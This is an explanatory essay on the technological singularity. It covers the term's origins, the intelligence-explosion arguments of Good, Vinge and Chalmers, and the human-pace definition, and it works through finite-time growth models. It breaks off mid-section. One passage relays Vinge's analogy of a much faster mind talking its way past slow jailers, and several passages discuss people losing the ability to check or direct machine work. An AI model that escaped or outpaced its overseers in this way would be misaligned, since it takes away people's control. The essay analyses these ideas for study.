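# The technological singularity as a date after which humans cannot keep pace, and the dispute over runaway growth in finite time

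## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technological change becomes so fast that human life can no longer continue in its familiar form. People use the term for at least two claims. One is the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would improve far beyond human intelligence. The other is weaker and gives the human-pace definition of the singularity, a date after which unenhanced people (those without technical additions to their brains) can no longer follow or steer technological change. Neither claim requires anything to become infinite, though the word suggests infinity because in mathematics it can mean a point where a formula has no finite value, and some models of technological growth have such a point at a calculable date.

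### Origins of the term

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological progress is a second-hand report of a remark by John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on early electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

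The sentence ends a paragraph about another of von Neumann's worries, that a future civilisation might lose interest in abstract science. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, does not separate von Neumann's words from his own, and does not mention intelligent machines. He was also working against a deadline, and in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as hasty and uncorrected. The remark is a poor basis for attributing a worked-out theory to von Neumann.

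Three later authors gave the idea most of its present content. The statistician I. J. Good added the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the creation of superhuman intelligence the defining event in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and argued that people's models of the future would fail at that point. The inventor Ray Kurzweil widened the term to a period of very rapid change in which people merge with their technology, in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

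These authors disagree about what von Neumann meant. Vinge thought he was "still thinking of normal progress", not of superhuman minds. Kurzweil took the remark to mean that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only that it accelerates. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) suggested, explicitly as a guess, that von Neumann meant a finite-time singularity, a date by which a quantity in a mathematical model exceeds every finite value. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase is not enough to establish what von Neumann meant, but Vinge's reading adds the least to it.

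### Nine meanings and three schools

By 2010 the term had gathered so many senses that Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, drew up a list of them. Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Kurzweil is the best-known proponent.
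- Self-improving technology: better technology makes the development of further technology faster. The computer scientist Gary Flake has put forward this version.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves, and the improved systems do the same again. This is Good's idea.
- Emergence of superintelligence: the singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, by whatever route. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation, defined it this way.
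- Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge, as Vinge argued.
- Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial intelligences succeed humanity. Sandberg traces this sense to the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, among others.
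- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis forces the system to behave differently. The physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West have worked on models of this type.
- Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment at which acceleration gives way to slowing. Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, is one proponent.
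- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time.

Sandberg wrote "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible" where the last entry's proponents would be named. The only possible exception he found was the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose Omega Point theory information becomes infinite at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Even in that theory, nothing comes after the singularity, and no observer reaches it in a finite amount of subjective time.

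The meaning closest to the mathematical term has almost no defenders. Sandberg complained that the word still leads critics to assume that every version involves a mathematical infinity, and to ignore the whole subject "as unphysical". But an argument that progress cannot become infinite counts against only the ninth of these meanings. Machines could still outdo human designers, and what follows could still be impossible to foresee. Some of the other meanings conflict with one another. On the inflexion-point view, for example, the singularity is when progress begins to slow down.

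Sandberg sorted the main uses into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited the grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who described three similar "schools" and called the prediction horizon the "Event Horizon". The third group combines two entries on the list. Self-improving technology fits fairly well with accelerating change, which in Yudkowsky's version also involves technological change feeding on itself. The remaining entries fall outside the three groups. Yudkowsky dismissed one of them, the inflexion point, as a definition that identifies a moment but supports no further conclusion.

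Yudkowsky's main contribution was to separate a modest claim from a bold one within each school. For accelerating change, the modest claim is that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The bold claim adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision. For the event horizon, the modest claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange. The bold claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as smart as another can predict it. For the intelligence explosion, the modest claim is that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. The bold claim is that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so the loop runs away until it produces superintelligence.

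The modest claims support one another, but the bold ones mostly clash. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Anyone who makes this forecast is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after faster minds have taken over the research. Kurzweil comes very close to this when he writes that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than the unaided brain. The bold event-horizon claim also has its own weakness, because a weak chess player who cannot say which move a much stronger program will make can still say with some confidence who will win.

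Ulam's report used the word thirty-five years before Vinge's essay, which quotes it, although Yudkowsky also held that Vinge coined the word and that the event-horizon thesis is its original meaning. Vinge's essay does not fit neatly into one school, since it describes both the self-improvement loop and the failure of prediction. Sandberg observed that it uses several meanings at once. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, writers have used "singularity" so inconsistently that researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) have largely stopped using it.

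The human-pace definition is closest to the prediction horizon, though it is not listed separately among the nine. The two differ because a person may fail to predict an invention and still have no trouble understanding it once it exists. Kurzweil comes near the human-pace definition when he asks whether there is a point at which humans cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answers that for unenhanced humans there clearly is.

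### The shapes of growth

Several of these meanings concern how fast something grows. In linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. In exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. In everyday English, "exponential" often means only "very fast". In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising without limit, and the doubling times shrink towards zero. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind of super-exponential growth with a finite-time singularity.

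The table compares four quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. It includes the double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, because it is super-exponential but has no finite-time singularity.

| Years (t) | Linear: 1 + t/2 | Exponential: 2^(t/2) | Double exponential: 2^(2^(t/2) − 1) | Hyperbolic: 4/(4 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
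| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 5.15 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 6.36 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no value |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | no meaningful value |

All four quantities double in the first two years, so an observer who measured only at the start and end of that period could not tell them apart. The linear quantity then takes four years to double again, while the exponential one keeps doubling every two years. The second and third doublings of the double exponential take about 1.2 and 0.8 years. Those of the hyperbola take 1 and 0.5 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

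Shrinking doubling times therefore produce a finite-time singularity only if they shrink fast enough. The double exponential has a finite value at every date. After twenty years that value has 308 digits, and it keeps growing. Kurzweil reports growth of this type for the price-performance of computing. The hyperbola's doubling times of 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on never add up to more than four years, so any number of doublings fits in before the fourth year ends. Its growth rate after t years is 1/(4 − t), which is 25 per cent a year at the start, 100 per cent after three years and 400 per cent after three and three-quarters. A feedback loop can produce such a curve if growth speeds up further growth strongly enough.

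### A singularity in a formula and in a model

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function need not become large there. The absolute value of x, which is x without its sign, has a singularity at zero only because its graph has a sharp corner. The hyperbola has a singularity at t = 4 because its formula calls for division by zero. The curve passes 1,000 about a day and a half before that date and a million about two minutes before it. Its values eventually exceed any limit but never reach infinity, as Kurzweil notes of the similar function 1/x, and at t = 4 it has no value. Past t = 4 the formula gives negative numbers, which make no sense for a quantity such as economic output.

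Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. A hyperbola has a milder type of singularity, called a pole. If von Neumann was thinking of a hyperbola, "essential" probably had its ordinary meaning of "fundamental".

A model has a finite-time singularity when its equations give finite values up to a certain date, those values grow without bound as the date approaches, and the equations cannot forecast beyond it. Nagy and colleagues stress that this does not mean the real quantity will reach infinity. They expect the real system to change its behaviour before the date, so that a different model is needed. For example, in an idealised description of a coin spinning on a table, the wobble speeds up towards an infinite rate at a definite moment, but a real coin wobbles faster and faster and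 then abruptly stops.

Astrophysicists borrowed the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where density is infinite in theory. An event horizon surrounds the centre. No light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see past it, but Kurzweil points out that everything one could measure at the horizon is finite. The technological singularity can mean infinite progress, which corresponds to the centre, or a prediction horizon, which corresponds to the event horizon.

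Exponential growth has no singularity. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates "remain finite", and his Singularity is the "nearly vertical" phase of an exponential curve. But how steep an exponential looks depends on the scale of the graph. Any ten years of it look the same as any other ten once the vertical axis is adjusted to fit, so the curve has no special date, unlike the hyperbola, whose formula sets the date at t = 4. LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, gives Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as 2045. Getting such a date from an exponential requires comparing the curve with something else, such as the computing power of human brains or the speed at which people can learn.

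## How does an intelligence explosion differ from a date after which people cannot keep up?

The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about machines, while the human-pace definition compares how fast technology changes with how fast unenhanced people can deal with the changes. A fast intelligence explosion would almost certainly make technology change faster than people can follow. But that could also happen without an explosion, and a slow explosion might leave people time to adjust.

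### Good's argument

Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He meant a machine that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. His argument has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
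3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successors, until they leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine in the twentieth century. His third step is less obvious than it looks, since a machine could beat every human designer and still be unable to improve on its own design. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it designs better than people do, it can design a machine beyond that limit, and therefore one better than itself.

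This argument works only if "people" means the same thing throughout. Good compared the machine with individuals, but building computers takes large teams, laboratories and factories. A machine that outperforms any single engineer might not outperform the team that built it.

The fourth step also needs more support than Good provided. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but each machine could improve on the last by less and less, in which case the improvements might never add up to much. He also gave no timetable, and his reasoning is the same whether each new design takes a day or fifty years.

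Good is often quoted as saying that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He added a condition, which Vinge kept when quoting him, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good therefore allowed for a future in which people still direct machines far more intelligent than they are.

Parts of the idea are older than Good's famous 1965 paper. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes a 1951 forecast by the computing pioneer Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing had in mind machines that learn and improve. According to the timeline, Good described the specific mechanism of the explosion in 1959.

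### Vinge's version

Vinge considered the decisive event to be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any means, and he described four ways it could happen. Computers might "wake up". Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together. People might become so closely connected to computers that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He suspected that combining people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing people.

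The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement. In 1993 he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising things "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

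He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Some researchers in 1992 believed that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which would have made the computers of the day up to ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case, he wrote, people would have very powerful machines, but hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and then end, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it.

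Vinge expected a sudden change, by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, and would create still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale.

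Vinge thought prediction would fail for the same reason. People forecast the future with models in which humans do the inventing, and he expected those models to become useless once something else did it. As evidence he cited science-fiction writers, who had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead and now felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty shows what one profession found hard to imagine. Vinge admitted he had only analogies for what would come afterwards.

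Vinge wrote in the essay that without superhuman minds there would be a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed". People in that future would fail to keep up with their own technology, yet he did not count it as the Singularity, so his definition differs from the human-pace one.

### The premise on which the explosion rests

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His version runs:

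1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of motivation. Chalmers thought lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

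He gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argued that programmers can usually extend whatever method gave them a working system. Brain emulation is an exception because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

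The third premise contains Good's loop, and it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations.

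Suppose instead that the returns diminish, as in Chalmers's own example, where a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is still better than the one before, and the series never ends. But the gains together come to only about 21 per cent, so a feedback loop can run for ever without causing an explosion.

Chalmers added that the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He thought it unlikely that evolution had stopped near the upper limit. He answered the objection about diminishing returns by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that the difference between them is small on the scale of possible minds, yet it separates someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing also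 had training, colleagues and good timing, and a comparison between two humans is slight evidence about machines many generations later.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected though that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as an improvement of at least a fixed size. That keeps the argument valid, but it must then assume that such steps will always be possible.

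The same reply discusses a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences. It replaces the ultraintelligent machine with a "superteacher", who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which few people expect. Chalmers thought the parody probably fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because the human brain limits what any pupil can become. AI design may well differ in both respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot establish the conclusion.

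Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion works for any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability, so the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is a plausible example of such an ability. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, which Chalmers thought more likely for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. An explosion could leave machines far beyond people in some fields and close to them in others.

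### Falling behind, seen from outside and inside

Kurzweil emphasized how the change will look to people. He wrote that growth rates will stay finite but become so extreme that the resulting changes "will appear to rupture the fabric of human history" from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". The chapter dates the change only to sometime before mid-century, which fits the usual date of 2045.

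Kurzweil expects a rupture because brains are slow. He wrote that the basic operations of neurons take several million times longer than those of electronic circuits, so a person's capacity to take in new information stays roughly fixed while human knowledge grows exponentially. This argument does not require machines to design their successors, because a fixed capacity and growing knowledge are enough for people to fall behind. Kurzweil does, however, expect machines to exceed human intelligence.

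By this definition, the singularity depends on the observer. People who merge with their technology, as Kurzweil hopes they will, may notice no rupture, while their unenhanced neighbours lose track of events in the same year. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) examined this contrast in detail, comparing "insiders", who are software minds living in a virtual society that runs on faster and faster computers, with "outsiders", the ordinary humans watching.

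The outsiders fall behind in stages. At first they can record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, but the lag keeps growing. If the insiders live a thousand times faster, a recording made in one of the outsiders' days takes nearly three years to watch at a speed humans can follow. Later the outsiders' instruments cannot record fast enough, and only coarse statistics remain, such as how much heat the computers give off. Hutter doubted that the outsiders would by then connect what they saw with intelligence. He also argued from information theory that efficient societies compress their information, and that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise.

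Insiders may not notice the speed-up if their minds and surroundings accelerate by the same factor, because a day would still feel like a day. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down, and the humans in it would seem slower but no less intelligent. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone observing it.

Chalmers thought Hutter's conclusion went too far. Some processes in the insiders' world would probably not speed up, so insiders could use them as clocks. Better algorithms would also change how insiders think, not just how fast. Hutter's conclusion is most secure if everything speeds up uniformly, which is unlikely in a society that designs new kinds of mind. Still, he and Chalmers agreed that outsiders are unlikely to follow the whole process.

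Faster minds and more intelligent minds could leave people behind in different ways. Hutter noted that if humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence, outsiders would lag behind the insiders' world but could still understand a recording of it by slowing it down. Vinge made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach a human insight.

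### Where the two claims come apart

Several possible futures would satisfy one claim and not the other. The simplest is a loop that dies out, like the one that stops at 21 per cent. AI systems improve their successors, but people have little trouble keeping up. A larger burst might squeeze ten years of progress into one and then die out. People would fall behind for a while and then catch up, so the burst would not mark a date after which they can *no longer* keep pace.

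People can also lose track without an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considered what would happen if AI made research ten times faster and had no other effect. If A(t) is the path that AI's abilities would have followed with human researchers alone, the new path is A(10t). An ability that used to double every two years would now double steadily about every ten weeks. Growth would keep its old form, whether exponential or linear. But society would get a decade of the old progress every year, which Ord thought was enough to bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

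People could become unable to keep up with machines even if progress never sped up. Sandberg's overview of singularity models includes a linear takeover, in which machines improve at a steady rate and at some point pass humans, with no unusual jump that year. People might then be unable to follow the machines' work because it had become too difficult, rather than because it arrived too quickly.

In a speed explosion, processors design faster processors in ever shorter cycles. Chalmers pointed out that this could happen without any machine becoming more intelligent than a person. He asked readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. A person might be capable of each of its thoughts, but nobody could keep up with it.

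Good's argument applies however long each generation takes, so people could cope with an intelligence explosion, at least for a long time. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. That takes less than a year if each generation takes a week, but almost five centuries if each takes ten years, which gives laws, schools and professions time to change.

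The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting because ordinary growth would eventually reach the same point. IQ scores, for example, have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this gives 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. His reply is sound, but it means that his argument depends heavily on the time limits in its premises. These limits also connect the explosion to the question of whether humans can keep pace.

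### Four senses of keeping pace

Neither Kurzweil nor Hutter defined keeping pace exactly. It can mean at least four things, and people could lose them at different times:

- **Understanding.** Someone can learn how a new device works, or why a result is true. Hutter's outsiders lose this when slow-motion study no longer helps them.
- **Checking.** People can tell whether a result is right without knowing how anyone found it. To confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third, it is enough to multiply them, however obscure the method that produced them. Checking is much harder where the consequences take years to appear, as with advice on economic policy.
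- **Deciding.** People choose what the technology is for, and can stop or redirect it before the outcome is settled. Good's docile machine preserves this even after understanding has gone.
- **Adapting.** Laws, occupations, education and habits change fast enough to work under the new conditions.

A machine-designed medicine could separate all four. Perhaps nobody understands why it works, but a clinical trial can show that it does, regulators can decide whether to allow it, and doctors can learn to prescribe it. If the number of promising medicines rose tenfold, as it might under Ord's A(10t), while each trial still needed several years and thousands of patients, there would be too few trials to test them all. Checking would then fail first, even though each medicine would be as easy to check as before.

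People's ability to make decisions is especially vulnerable to a difference in thinking speed. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out. If the jailers took a week to consider one of his suggestions, he would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to prepare the next. Even if they understood each suggestion perfectly, they would be badly placed to control him.

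Adaptation may depend more on institutions and generations than on intelligence. Vinge had the impression that radical ideas took decades to spread through the culture in the mid-1960s but only about eighteen months by the early 1990s. Kurzweil remarked that a generation of technology used to last longer than a human generation and now lasts only a few years. A worker who trains once for a forty-year career therefore has to adapt several times, even if none of the technology is hard to understand.

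The date also depends on whether "people" means each person or humanity as a whole. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, so if the standard is that each person should understand the technology around them, the date passed long ago. The definition is only interesting if it refers to people collectively, with their experts, institutions and ordinary tools. Even then, people could stop understanding one field decades before another, and they could lose the ability to make decisions before or after they lose understanding. A set of overlapping periods is therefore more likely than the single date in the human-pace definition.

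### Does the date depend on an arbitrary threshold?

The main objection to the human-pace definition is that an exponential curve has no special point. Even the "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says a trend becomes noticeable, is not one. The forecaster must therefore set the date by choosing how much change is too much for people to keep up with.

Choosing a threshold is not always arbitrary. Kurzweil tells a parable about a lake whose owner sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of the water, goes away for a few weeks, and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The lily pads' growth has no special point, but the lake has a limited area, so there is a real date on which they cover it. Likewise, if people can absorb only a certain amount of change, there is a real date on which change exceeds that amount.

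The date on which machines overtake people has one advantage over the shape of a progress curve, which is that it does not depend on the scale used to measure progress. Ord noted that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo points, the standard rating of players, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, since Elo is essentially the logarithm of those odds. A program overtakes the world champion on the same day on either scale, because changing the scale does not change which player is stronger.

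Nobody knows how fast a pace of change people can absorb, so the date is uncertain. Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which would make the pace in 2045 about 23 times that of 2000. Suppose that this is the fastest pace people can absorb. If they could absorb ten times as much, the date would come about 3.3 doublings, or 33 years, later, in 2078. If they could absorb only a tenth as much, it would have been 2012.

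The error in the date depends on the doubling time. If the pace of change doubled every year, the same tenfold disagreement would move the date by only 3.3 years. On a hyperbola, the disagreement moves the date less and less as the singularity approaches. In the example 4/(4 − t), the growth rate passes 1,000 per cent a year about five weeks before the end and 10,000 per cent less than four days before it, so a tenfold difference in the threshold moves the date by about a month. The next tenfold difference moves it by about three days. Kurzweil cannot claim this precision for his date because, as Ord notes, he thought growth towards a mathematical singularity unlikely.

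Human capacity may also grow. "Unenhanced" people can still use computers, and Vinge thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Suppose that better tools and institutions double what people can absorb every twenty years, while the pace of change doubles every ten. The ratio of pace to capacity then doubles every twenty years, so a tenfold disagreement about how much people can absorb moves the date by about 66 years. If capacity grew as fast as the pace of change, the pace would never overtake it.

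Kurzweil's unit of progress is another problem. He counts in years of progress at the year 2000's rate, and estimates that the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty such years. Nobody can measure human capacity in that unit, or say with confidence that one decade contained twice as much progress as another. The four senses of keeping pace are easier to measure separately. Examples are how long experts take to verify a result and how long a legislature takes to respond to a new product.

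The objection therefore defeats a precise date such as 2045 if that date assumes the pace of change doubles once a decade. The claim that change will at some time become too fast for unenhanced people could still be true, because it requires only that the pace keep rising faster than their capacity. A narrow range of dates would require much faster growth, such as an intelligence explosion or a speed-up as large as Ord's could produce.

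## How could growth reach infinity by a fixed date?

A growing quantity exceeds every finite value by a fixed date if its doubling times add up to a finite total. The best-known argument that AI could set off such runaway growth starts from the steady improvement of computers.

### Researchers who speed up with their computers

Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems with the same abilities then take over the work, running on the computers they improve. Chalmers quotes a version of this scenario that Yudkowsky published in 1996, which begins, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is the amount of thinking a researcher does in a year at the original speed.

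The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and so on. These are the doubling times of the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), where t is time in years, so the computers' speed passes every finite value before the fourth year ends.

Chalmers supposed that every two subjective years of work also made the machines 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many of these gains would fit into the same four years, so intelligence, like speed, would pass every finite value. But if the gains shrank as in his example of diminishing returns, the extra speed would only bring the machines to their 21 per cent limit sooner.

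The economist Robin Hanson (1996), replying to Yudkowsky on a mailing list, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also wanted a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that nothing justified continuing the series of doublings forever, and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a technical argument. He still considered the series pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence.

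Hanson's second objection is more serious. The historical doublings took roughly equal numbers of calendar years, but Ord notes that they needed more and more labour. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one needs m times as much work as the last. Researchers also become twice as fast with each doubling, so each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the one before. When m is below 2, all the doublings together take 4/(2 − m) years, which is 4 years if m is 1, 8 years if m is 1.5 and 40 years if m is 1.9. When m is 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. Growth can therefore still reach infinity by a fixed date if research keeps getting harder, as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

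The argument goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, although his equations are about the number of researchers, not their speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected machine intelligence to become cheaper than human intelligence, so that money could buy a growing community of artificial computer scientists. He used two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = ac

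Here c is the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. In the second equation, the percentage growth of x is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a to 0.1733, so that a community that stayed at its starting size would double x every four years.

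Combining the two gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. This takes about 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01 (Solomonoff's printed figures are about a tenth of a year longer). Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff based his forecast on R = 0.1. At that value the community takes 5.3 years to double, so nothing dramatic happens for almost half the period. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high" but considered a growth factor of at least 100 very likely. He identified the critical assumption as being that computing costs would keep falling. They had done so until then only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, moving from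 vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

### The power law and its date

Most recent models use a single equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the ability or efficiency of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and p is the feedback exponent. In the doubling series, p is 2. Researchers working at a constant speed would raise A at the rate kA, which is exponential growth. If their speed is instead proportional to A, they do A times as much work in the same time, so the rate becomes kA².

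The equation can be solved in four steps, starting from a value A0 at time 0:

1. Put everything that involves A on one side: A^(−p) dA = k dt.
2. Integrate both sides from the start to time t. If p is not 1, this gives (A0^(1 − p) − A^(1 − p))/(p − 1) = kt.
3. Rearrange: A^(p − 1) = 1/(A0^(1 − p) − k(p − 1)t).
4. If p is above 1, the denominator on the right starts positive and falls steadily. It reaches zero at t* = 1/(k(p − 1)A0^(p − 1)), and A exceeds every finite value before then.

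If p is 1, the solution is the exponential A0e^(kt). If p is below 1, the denominator in the rearranged equation no longer approaches zero, and A grows more slowly than an exponential. It grows as the square of time for p = 1/2 and linearly for p = 0.

The table shows four exponents with k = 0.25 and A0 = 1.

| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
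| 2 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 | no value |
| 20 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | no meaningful value |
| 30 | 269 | 1,808 | 1,048,576 | no meaningful value |
| 39 | 903 | 17,154 | about 10^16 | no meaningful value |
| 40 | 1,024 | 22,026 | no value | no meaningful value |

For p = 2 the singularity comes after 4 years, and the curve is the hyperbola 4/(4 − t). For p = 1.1 it comes after 40 years, and for p = 1 it never comes. After 4 years the curves for p = 1.1 and p = 1 have reached 2.87 and 2.72, which differ by less than 6 per cent. By then the growth rate of the p = 1.1 curve has risen from 25 per cent a year to about 28. Anyone whose measurements are off by 10 per cent could easily mistake one curve for the other, or either of them for the curve with p = 0.9.

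The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same behaviour in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and set k and the starting value to 1, which puts the singularity at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a date of 1, and an exponent of 1.01 gives a date of 100. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

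The starting level, A0, also matters less when p is close to 1. Doubling A0 halves the wait if p is 2, but shortens it by only about 7 per cent if p is 1.1.

The argument still works if real growth does not follow the power law exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that if growth is at least kA^p, with p above 1, the singularity comes no later than t*. Extra bursts of progress can only bring it forward. But growth has to meet this minimum at every level of A from the starting level upwards, without limit.

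### How AI labour could push the exponent above 1

Recent versions of the argument derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe ordinary technological progress:

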